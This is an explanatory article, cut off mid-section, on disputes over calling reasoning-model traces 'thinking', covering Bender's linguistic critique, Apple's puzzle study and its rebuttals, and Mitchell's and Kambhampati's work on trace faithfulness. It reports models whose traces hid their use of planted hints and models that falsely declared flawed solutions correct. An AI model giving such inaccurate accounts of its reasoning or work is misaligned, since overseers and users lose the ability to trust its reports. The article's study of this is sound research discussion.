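# Critics of calling AI reasoning traces "thinking": Emily Bender, Melanie Mitchell and Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

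## What a reasoning trace is, and Emily Bender's case against calling it thinking

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of text before its answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in 2024, and Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others followed. Names for this text include chain of thought, thinking tokens and intermediate tokens. "Reasoning trace" can serve as a label without settling whether the text is reasoning. The companies call it "thinking" in their products, and some researchers object. The linguist Emily Bender objects to the words themselves. The computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Subbarao Kambhampati doubt that the text explains the answer that follows it. Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" argued in June 2025 that the models fail on puzzles past a certain size.

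A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Every new token depends on the tokens before it, so the trace becomes part of the input for the answer. To train a reasoning model, developers take an ordinary language model and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass tests. For each problem the model generates many attempts, each a trace followed by an answer. The program marks the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make the text of successful attempts more probable and that of failed ones less so. The mark usually depends on the answer alone, so a muddled trace that ends in the right answer gets full marks. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published its training method in January 2025, added small rewards for layout and for keeping to one language, but none for correct steps in the trace.

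The phrase "chain of thought" is older than these models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that a language model did better on arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt included examples solved step by step. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) point out in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that Wei and colleagues left open whether the network was reasoning, but put "Elicits Reasoning" in the paper's title.

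Few users see the trace itself. OpenAI has withheld the raw text since 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Their products show a trace summary, a shorter, rewritten version. DeepSeek's R1, which showed the full raw text when it launched in 2025, was the notable exception. The labels that companies chose in those years all present the process as thinking: ChatGPT's read "Thought for" so many seconds, Anthropic introduced "extended thinking", and DeepSeek named its button "DeepThink". In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck later told Quanta Magazine that anyone could go and look at the chain of thought, but OpenAI had published only a summary, which two human experts had produced with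 the help of another of its models.

### Wishful mnemonics

Bender's case starts from a complaint that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976 about the names programmers give to their code. Bender and Inie (2026) take it up in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. McDermott imagined a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. The name assumes what the researcher has yet to show, and people who read the code, the researcher most of all, come away believing that the program understands something when all anyone has shown is that it runs. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He proposed calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding.

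The example closely fits reasoning models. LaCroix and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen 3 has a switch named enable_thinking. If it were renamed enable_G0034, turning it on would still make the model write more text before its answer, and the model would still tend to do better on hard problems, but the name would no longer imply an explanation for the improvement.

Bender, of the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie, of the IT University of Copenhagen, sort the misleading words by what they attribute to the machine. The most prominent are words for cognition, including verbs such as "think" and "recognize", nouns such as "skills", and the terms "chain of thought" and "reasoning". Words for failures are also on the list, because saying that a model "ignored" an instruction implies that it could have paid attention. Other phrasings, such as "ChatGPT helps the students", present the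 software as an agent and leave out the people who built it or chose to use it. Words like "asked", "told" and "lied" present the exchange as communication, which requires someone who means to convey something. Bender and Inie blame design as much as vocabulary for this last group, since a chat window and a program that outputs "I" encourage people to use such words.

With P. Zukerman they extended the list to eight categories in a 2026 paper on scientific texts, news articles and company blogs. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, summarises the replacements they propose: a mistake becomes an error, an answer becomes an output, a model "reflects" bias instead of "showing" it, and words of emotion should not be used at all. Bender and Inie then published a vocabulary guide, "How to talk about 'AI' without adding to the anthropomorphization", in the newsletter Mystery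 AI Hype Theater 3000 on 25 June 2026. It is hard to imagine anyone adopting some of its suggestions, such as "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" for "AI agent", which is no more neutral than the phrase it replaces. The rule behind the substitutions is more useful than most of them: say who is using the system and for what, and ask what a model is good for instead of what it is good at.

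LaCroix and colleagues use the term "glosslighting" to explain why these words persist even if they mislead. A speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, the audience hears the familiar meaning, and the speaker can fall back on the technical sense when someone objects. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The explanation fits the 2022 paper, which has a careful text and a confident title. It doesn't fit Bubeck well, because he told Quanta Magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would". That claim leaves him no technical sense to fall back on, so it should be answered on its merits.

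Bender and Inie's argument goes much further than McDermott's. They write that even flawless performance of a task that people associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent, which rules out in advance the kind of evidence that most researchers would bring. McDermott only put the burden of proof on the researcher, who might still show that G0034 deserved its old name.

### Form, meaning and the imagined author

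Their reason comes from an older argument about language. Bender (2024) says her work on the subject began with a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, written in reaction to widespread claims about language models. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form, or strings of words, cannot learn this relation however much text it gets, because it has no access to what is outside language. They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It becomes so good at predicting their messages that it can impersonate one of them. But when the other islander, with a bear approaching, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no basis for an answer, because it has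 never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with anything outside the messages.

Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such output seems meaningful because of how people read. Readers use what they know about the author, and the common ground they share, to work out what the author must have been trying to convey, rather than extracting a meaning contained in the words. This involves imagining a mind behind the text, which people do by reflex even when a machine produced it. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. His secretary, who was trying it out, asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her conversation. Bender applies the point to "reasoning" in a footnote, arguing that the system models which words tend to follow which, and the people testing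 it interpret the result as reasoning.

A reasoning trace should trigger the reflex more than most text does. Readers may discount an answer a little because they know it is meant for them, but a trace, with its "wait" and "aha", reads like someone muttering alone, which people seldom suspect of being a performance.

The argument from form fits reasoning models less well than it fitted the models of 2020. Bender and Koller allowed that a learner able to use unit tests, which are small checks of what a piece of code does when it runs, would have partial access to the code's meaning. Reinforcement learning against checked answers is close to that case, because the learning algorithm receives information about whether the program ran or the sum was correct, which is more than word order. This training still doesn't provide a listener, so the point about communicative intent holds. But Bender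 still writes in 2026 that chatbots fundamentally only manipulate linguistic form, and for models trained this way the claim needs more defence than she gives it.

Philosophers have also challenged inferences from how a model was made to what it cannot do. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, argue that "it only predicts the next word" rules out reasoning only if the two descriptions conflict. Often they do not, just as an account of someone's neurons does not rule out an account of their reasons. Predicting the word that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a small logic problem. This seems right, but it shows only that training on prediction leaves room for reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues would allow talk of a model's beliefs, desires and knowledge, on a lean understanding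 of those words. They are more cautious about rational deliberation, which they list with consciousness among the more demanding capacities, whereas the product label "Thought for 20 seconds" is a claim that the model deliberated.

### One sentence in Bender's terms

Suppose a user who has just watched a trace scroll past says: "The model thought for 20 seconds and realised its mistake." On Bender and Inie's advice the sentence might become:

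> I used the software to work out the total. It generated text for 20 seconds before the output. That text contains one figure, then the word "wait", then a different figure, and the output repeats the second figure.

The rewrite is four times as long as the original and lists the events without explaining, as the original does, that the second figure replaced the first because the first was wrong. It also drops the useful expectation that a model will tend to do better on a hard problem if it generates more text before answering.

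The rewrite is better mostly because it removes "realised". People can only realise things that are true, so anyone who says the model realised its mistake is asserting that the first figure was wrong and the second is right, quite possibly without checking either. The rewrite avoids that assertion and makes it clear that the figures still need checking. It also describes the 20 seconds as running time, which varies with hardware and load and is a poor measure of care. If the product displays only a summary of the trace, the rewrite needs another clause, because the user has not seen the text in which the figure changed, only a description of it.

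"Realised" does more harm here than "thought". A user could keep the first half of the sentence and change the second to "and then gave a different figure". That would give Bender most of what she wants without making the sentence longer.

### What evidence could settle the matter

Bender makes one claim about what intelligence is and another about how certain words affect people, and either could be true without the other. If flawless performance would not make a system intelligent, then the unit distance proof is not evidence against her claim about intelligence, and a model's failure at a children's puzzle is not evidence for it. Grzankowski and colleagues have separate reasons for discounting isolated failures. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" receives the word in chunks of several letters, so its problem is more like bad eyesight than bad arithmetic. People asked "How many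 animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" readily answer "two", though the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason.

An account of mechanism might bear on the conceptual claim, and Bender asks for one. She holds that claims about a system's capabilities lack support without a theory of how it produces better results than chance. That is a fair demand to make of a science, but it looks too strict as a condition for using the word "thinking", since people credited one another with thought long before anybody had a theory of how brains do it.

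Experiments can test the other claim, that such words promote misplaced trust and over-reliance. Bender and Inie offer little direct evidence for it. They cite research in which people associated more competence with "artificial intelligence" than with "decision support systems", and a 2025 article which found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. Neither finding concerns the word "thinking" above a trace. Studies of readers, such as the before-and-after surveys in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), come closer. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) raises a related worry, that a law in which "AI makes a decision" obscures who chose the data, the thresholds and the use. That would be a defect in the law even if every user remained sceptical.

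### The words as shorthand

People often talk about machines this way, mostly without harm. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the habit the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it were a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a phone that "thinks we're in the car park", and argues that such talk is harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to urge a machine to try harder.

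That safeguard fails with language models because taking the figure of speech seriously is useful. Researchers found in 2022 that adding "think step by step" to a prompt improves the results. Shanahan concluded that people should keep reminding themselves how the systems work. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies ever having meant that a model is "just" a predictor of words. The issue for Shanahan is when a word can be used without caveats. "Belief" applies most naturally to a creature that can check whether the pot is full and change what it says accordingly, so the need for caution shrinks as systems gain cameras, web access and the ability to run code. The same standard could distinguish the cases in the worked example. A system that runs its program, gets an error and then rewrites the program has a better claim to having "found its mistake" than one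 that merely generates "wait".

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever offer a bolder defence. They observe that the impression of dealing with a speaker soon fades with ELIZA but not with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that a more durable impression may just be a stronger ELIZA effect. That may be so, but someone who explains every improvement as a stronger illusion has, like Bender, stopped treating behaviour as evidence.

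In the Quanta Magazine essay, the writer grants that "reasoning" is a wishful mnemonic but intends to keep using it, much as people speak of an engine's horsepower without believing that it contains horses. The comparison is attractive but a little too kind, because horsepower is a unit with a fixed value, while "reasoning" has no agreed measure. A reasoning model also produces pages of text that look exactly like reasoning, whereas no engine produces anything a driver could mistake for a horse.

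Researchers increasingly describe AI systems in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured this by hiding the word for the system in each sentence of an abstract and having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if a human pronoun fit better in at least one sentence. In the main archive of computational linguistics papers, the share of such abstracts rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. In a broader set of 158,847 computer science papers, they report that it rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and to 48% for papers on language models. Their own chart of these data shows lower values, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The method measures human-like framing in general, not the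 use of "thinking" or "reasoning" specifically.

Ibrahim and Cheng do not want to abolish the language. They say that thinking of models in human terms helped researchers invent chain-of-thought prompting. The analogy led to an experiment that worked, which is a good reason not to treat such words as pure marketing. But they argue that it also narrows research, because researchers who think of reasoning as something people do in sentences will look for it in sentences. Shibo Hao and colleagues instead fed the model's internal state directly back in as its next input, without first converting it into a token. The intermediate steps of such a model leave no text for a user to read.

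## Apple's puzzle experiments and the rebuttals

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time. *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that accuracy fell to almost nothing once a puzzle passed a certain size, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to solve such problems. Critics replied within days, and the team answered them in a revised version that November.

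The team chose puzzles because outsiders rarely know which exam questions a model met in training. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better, so some of the older questions may have been in the training data. Researchers can enlarge a puzzle as far as they like without changing its rules. Shojaee and colleagues used four:

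- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a line that has one empty space, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
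- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Apple's researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek R1 with V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. They collected 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator replayed every list of moves, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

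On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero, which the team calls "accuracy collapse".

Two further findings suggested that the length of the solutions did not fully explain the collapse. The traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, but they shortened near the point of collapse, even though the models had plenty of their token allowance left. When the team put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the collapse still came at about the same puzzle size. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the work, as concluding from this result that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent".

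One objection to the algorithm test is that the models had already memorised the Hanoi method, so supplying it gave them nothing new. For the revision, the team repeated the test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and got the same result. But this second test is much weaker than the first. The Hanoi pseudocode generates each move in turn, while the Checker Jumping pseudocode tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it faithfully still has to search for the solution.

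### Output limits and compounding errors

Many critics of the paper said the models simply ran out of room to write their answers. This is easy to check for the Tower of Hanoi, where each move takes about 10 tokens to write. The last column of the table shows the chance that a model lists every move correctly if it gets each one right 99.73% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no error |
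|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | under 0.01% |

The models were already failing at eight disks, where 64,000 tokens would hold the complete list of moves 25 times over. The list first exceeds that limit at 13 disks, and the team removed all towers with more than 12 disks from the revised paper. They add that with 10 disks the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023, long before the models could have run out of tokens.

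The last column shows a better objection. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, point out that small errors compound, so a model could be excellent at single moves and still fail nearly every long puzzle. They add that the Apple team never compared its results with what compounding alone would predict.

Shojaee and colleagues reply with a test at "temperature zero", where a language model always picks the most likely next token instead of choosing partly at random among the likely ones. R1 did slightly worse this way. It failed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it had solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. Random sampling therefore doesn't explain the failures. But a model whose most likely token is wrong once in 370 moves will also fail on long lists of moves, even without randomness. The early first errors don't answer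 the objection either, because a steady error rate also produces early errors.

The team's data do count against the simplest version of the compounding theory. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so with a steady error rate the chance of success at eight should be roughly the square of the chance at seven. By Marcus's reading of the Apple chart, Claude solved a little under 80% of seven-disk puzzles, so it should have solved about 60% at eight, but it solved almost none. Its first errors at eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50, and a model that made errors that often would have solved fewer than 10% of the seven-disk puzzles. The individual moves must have become less reliable as the tower grew. R1 fits the simple theory better, since the square of its 18% success rate at seven disks is about 3%, and a model with that rate could easily fail all 25 attempts.

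In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) refine the simple theory to allow for steeper drops in accuracy. In their account, small inaccuracies build up in the network's attention mechanism, which weighs how much each earlier token matters for the next one. The output goes wrong when the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Because the typical error grows with the length of the task, accuracy stays near 100% on shorter tasks and then falls quickly as they get longer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate and, roughly, a count of the wrong tokens that could compete with the right one. If that count is four, a model that solves 80% of 127-move tasks will solve only about 17% of 255-move tasks, against 64% on the simple theory. They tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. It fitted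 most of the results well but failed completely in one case. If they are right, ordinary noise can cause a sudden drop in accuracy without any separate breakdown of reasoning.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) supports the same conclusion. The researchers took a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that needs over a million moves and gave each move to a fresh call of a language model, which received only the information needed for that move. They repeated each call until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If votes are independent and 99% of them are right, a lead of four leaves about one chance in 100 million of a wrong move. The system completed the puzzle without an error, and small non-reasoning models were good enough. Because people had decided how to divide up the task, the result is weak evidence about whether a model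 could have planned it. It does show that the single steps are easy and that the difficulty is in carrying them all out in one long text. *LEAD* (2026) similarly attributes failures on long tasks mostly to execution rather than planning.

### River Crossing

Compounding errors do not adequately explain the River Crossing results. With three pairs, the puzzle takes 11 moves, and the models mostly failed it, making their first error around move four. A model that gets one move in four wrong has only a 4% chance of making 11 correct moves, but compounding does not explain why the error rate is so high.

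*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) suggests this is because each crossing has to satisfy a rule about everyone at once, whereas a Hanoi move involves only the top disks. The solver also has to search among possible crossings, while a simple rule gives the next Hanoi move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect instead that the models saw few examples of River Crossing in training. That seems doubtful for three pairs, since the puzzle is a relabelled version of an old, popular one about jealous husbands.

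The team also made a mistake in the original paper by marking models wrong for failing to solve puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. The revision keeps only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The team explains that larger groups need a bigger boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but doesn't say that it had set impossible puzzles. It is right, though, that the models' failures from three pairs onward don't depend on the impossible ones.

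### The joke rebuttal

The most widely shared reply to Apple was a joke. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing and explains in a note that Claude would have been first author if the preprint server's rules had allowed it. The Decoder reports that Alex Lawsen never meant it as a genuine rebuttal and found its spread "kind of scary". *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes Lawsen's later explanation that, according to a researcher, reviewers regularly see serious conference submissions of about this quality, so readers had no way to recognise the satire.

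The rebuttal continued to mislead people for months. In November 2025, a journal club write-up with the same title as the Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shin, 2025), attributed it to Anthropic researchers, then corrected the mistake six days later. Khan and colleagues also cite the rebuttal as a serious finding.

Lawsen's rebuttal was still right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, but its argument about output limits mostly fails. An early version assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again after every move, which would fill 64,000 tokens at about seven disks in Tower of Hanoi. After readers objected, Lawsen raised the limit to 12 or 13 disks and conceded that the models' accuracy collapses well before that.

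Lawsen then argued that the models choose to stop early, and quoted an output from someone else's replication: "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may well explain why traces shrink on very large towers, but it can't explain an illegal move at move 40 of 255. Lawsen also takes the sentence in the output as a true report of why the model stopped, an assumption that critics of reasoning traces dispute.

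In the last test, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disk tower. They did so in under 5,000 tokens with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The program is a textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model can reproduce the method, but not that it could have discovered it.

### Does using a computer count?

Khan and colleagues set models a harder task than writing a textbook program. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat. It sometimes concluded confidently that solvable puzzles were "logically impossible", which weakens Lawsen's suggestion that models scored zero for recognising unsolvable ones. When it could write and run Python, o4-mini solved a version with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, after its first plan failed in its own simulation and it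 switched to another. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model with the same tool, ran a flawed plan and presented the invalid result as a solution. Khan and colleagues describe a handful of conversations and give no success rates, but in these examples having the tool was not enough, and o4-mini did better by using it to check its plan.

Shojaee and colleagues answer that a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand already knows the answers and wants to see whether the students understand. They also ask how a model that can't carry out simple steps could be expected to write complex code. But by 2025, models were already writing complex code despite such failures.

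Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation group METR, objected to drawing broader conclusions about reasoning from the paper. As The Decoder reports, he argued that the paper's defenders treat reasoning as all or nothing, when both people and models rely on learned shortcuts that generalise to varying degrees. People, for example, catch a ball without solving equations. A model that cannot print 32,000 moves but can write a script to print them has some grasp of the puzzle. Chan also saw the shorter traces as a sign of good judgement, a claim that goes beyond the evidence for the same reason as Lawsen's. His main argument is sound, because four puzzles, which the Apple team itself calls a narrow slice of reasoning, can't support a conclusion about reasoning in general.

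Marcus defends the paper on other grounds in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He grants that output limits matter for the largest towers but correctly notes that they don't explain failure at eight disks. If models need code to solve the puzzles, he counts that as a win for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs. He also accepts that many people would fail at eight disks, and replies that machines ought to do better, as calculators do. That is a fair standard for a product, but by adopting it he gives up the claim that failure shows an absence of reasoning, since nobody concludes that the people who fail can't reason.

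Marcus's most useful point is that these models are hard to trust. A model that succeeds with six disks gives "the illusion of mastery" but then fails with eight, and users cannot know in advance where it will start to fail.

### Newer models

After the joke came to light, Marcus wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that Apple's findings still looked basically correct, and approvingly quoted an engineer's description of language models as "decent solvers of already solved problems". Later results count against that description. Quanta Magazine recounts that reasoning models later reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the unit distance proof settled a previously unsolved problem. Bubeck says the model found the proof without software to check its work. Every step of a proof has to be valid, so at least one model in 2026 could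 get a long, unfamiliar argument right. This is strong evidence against a general barrier to reasoning, although for Bender no performance would settle whether the word applies.

It doesn't show how the same model would do at eight disks. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong", that they came from a training quirk in obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. The article gives no test results for this, and Bubeck added that it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. The follow-ups described above used models from 2025 or earlier, as did *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which retested the Tower of Hanoi with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models.

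Kambhampati thinks that the Apple results exposed an "inference horizon", the number of steps a model's training has prepared it to follow, and that newer models have extended it unevenly. If a rerun showed that the collapse had only moved from eight disks to eleven, his account would look better than Bubeck's.

### Inside the traces

The dispute over the collapse drew attention away from the paper's analysis of the traces, which matters most to someone reading one. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every complete list of moves from Claude's traces and ran each through the simulator. On small puzzles, a correct list often appeared early and was followed by incorrect ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the model produced incorrect lists first and reached the correct one late. On puzzles beyond the point of collapse, no list was correct, and the model often stuck with an early mistake. So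 when a trace continues after an apparent solution, a reader can't tell whether the model is about to improve on it or move away from a correct answer.

In one of the traces they print, Claude was given a tower of two disks, generated the correct three moves right away, and then repeated the same solution six times. In another, for River Crossing with two pairs, it wrongly flagged three rule violations, missed a real one, and then output "Perfect!" and an assurance that nobody had broken the rule. Such assurances are worth little until someone replays the moves. Checking the text by eye is hard enough that the team's own annotation places the missed violation on the wrong bank of the river. *BeyondBench* (2025) records a similar case in a small non-reasoning model, which made an illegal move at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle and at move 63 output a statement that every disk was in place.

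Shin complains, with some justification, that the team counted the tokens in the shrinking traces without describing what those traces contained. Despite its title, "The Illusion of Thinking" uses the industry's terms, calling the text "thinking" throughout and its length "reasoning effort". These terms make the gap easy to miss, because they make a shorter trace sound like a model that has stopped trying. The measurement shows only that the model generated less text, and length may not measure effort at all. The simulator can check whether a list of moves in the trace is legal, but not whether the model used that list to reach its answer.

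## Does the trace explain the answer? Melanie Mitchell and Subbarao Kambhampati

Someone who reads a trace to see where an answer came from usually assumes three things: that the text was useful to the model, that it is faithful (it reports what led to the answer), and that it works as an argument (the answer follows from its steps). A trace can have one of these properties without the others. A student who copies an answer from a neighbour and then writes out a flawless derivation has produced a good argument that doesn't show where the answer came from. Rough notes may be indispensable to the person who made them and mean nothing to anyone else.

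Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, and Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, both accept that the reasoning trace helps the model. Mitchell mainly questions whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer, and Kambhampati whether it is an argument for that answer.

### Mitchell on plausible text

Mitchell wrote *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an essay for her newsletter, when GPT-4 was still a leading model. She pointed out that developers train language models to produce plausible text, not accurate reports of their own workings. She suspected that the models often matched a problem to similar ones in their training data, and described a test of this by Wu and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 programs in ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. A human programmer would adjust easily, but GPT-4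 did much worse than in ordinary Python, even when the prompt told it to think step by step.

Reasoning models impressed Mitchell more. In a *Science* column of March 2025, which the blog post *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025) quotes at length, she called their results in maths, science and coding "undeniably impressive". She added that "reasoning" seemed to mean generating plausible-sounding steps, and that researchers had barely tested the models on problems without clear answers. In July 2026 she told Quanta Magazine that models are more accurate when they generate traces, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model. She also said that much of the text isn't useful and "you can actually take it out".

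An experiment directly supports the point about faithfulness. In 2025 Anthropic planted hints in questions and checked whether the traces mentioned them when the models used them. When the hints were more troubling, such as information supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, Claude's traces mentioned them 41% of the time and those of DeepSeek's R1 only 19%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reader could work through pages of apparently complete reasoning without learning that the model had used a hint. Planted hints are artificial, and the test catches omissions rather than false statements, but a reader can't detect these omissions from the trace alone.

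Mitchell thinks how much this matters depends on how the model is used. She compares reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which relies on statistical associations that nobody understands and seems to work anyway. If someone can check the result, how the model reached it may not matter much. Bubeck, of OpenAI, similarly finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than how they do it. Mitchell still wants "the right answer for the right reason", because most real problems have no checker, and an answer that is right by coincidence is no assurance that the next will be right.

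In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading people's faces, and failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Mitchell compares Hans to an AI system that did well at answering questions about scientific diagrams and could still answer them when researchers left the diagrams out.

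### Right answers from the wrong rule

Mitchell's group looked for this kind of success in reasoning models. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used the 480 puzzles in ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers built each puzzle around a simple idea, such as "inside and outside", and meant it to be easy for people. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received the grids as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, and had to return the finished grid and state the rule. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples through some other pattern, or didn't fit them at all.

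When the models could run code, o3 got 76% of the grids right, Gemini 60% and Claude 55%. People got 73%. But about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, against 19% for Claude and 7% for people. In one puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by code number and take the second smallest. That gave the right answer, but the code numbers were arbitrary, so renumbering the colours could have broken the rule.

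The gap between people and models is less certain than it looks from these figures. People saw pictures, so they had no code numbers to exploit. The team also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of these were shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, level with o3's, though nothing suggests that all of them were.

These rules were part of the models' answers, not their traces, so the study is only indirect evidence about traces. It is partly encouraging for people who read what models write, because in over 90% of the cases the team examined, the grid followed from the stated rule, so a reader could have spotted the shortcut. Given images instead of numbers, o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%, so its explanation was sometimes better than its answer. Still, a rule can match a grid without being how the model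 produced it. And when the team ran the same puzzle three times, all three rules fell into the same category in only about 55% of cases.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, a follow-up with Santa Fe co-authors, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) looked inside the networks instead. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, so that a rule that worked by luck would probably fail on at least one grid. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of single grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. This test is strict, since a model that knew every rule and filled in each grid correctly 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of the puzzles. They also found that puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced similar internal activity even when their rules differed a lot. The models therefore seem to have some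 general abstractions, though these correspond more to operations than to the ideas the designers had in mind.

### Kambhampati's question

In "Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!" (2026), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues ask whether the answer follows logically from the problem and the trace together, or whether the trace only makes the answer more probable. They set aside the question of whether models reason as people do, which they consider hard to pin down. They criticize only raw traces. They exclude summaries, and they also exclude the commands that a model sends to other software, because that software has to be able to interpret them.

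They also criticize DeepSeek's researchers for celebrating an "aha moment" in a trace from R1. They argue that a person who says "aha" has had a change of mind, whereas the only difference in the model is one more token in its input. But they seem to overlook the calculations that made "aha" more probable than other words at that point. The word itself doesn't show whether the network had detected an error or the text only resembled others in which people write "aha".

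Such questions are very hard to settle when a trace is written in ordinary prose, because R1 generates pages of text even for small problems and readers can interpret it in several ways. Kambhampati's group therefore chose a task in which a program can check every step.

### The maze experiment

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They generated the training examples with A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it considers, A\* adds the number of steps from the start, g, to an estimate of the steps remaining, h, which here is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. It then continues from the cell with the lowest g + h. The researchers had it print a "create" line whenever it listed a cell as a candidate and a "close" line whenever it took a cell off the list to explore from it.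 These lines form a record of the search, often thousands of tokens long.

1. The team trained a model from scratch on 500,000 examples, each with a maze, the record of A\* searching it, and the correct path. Given a new maze, the model generates a record and then a path.
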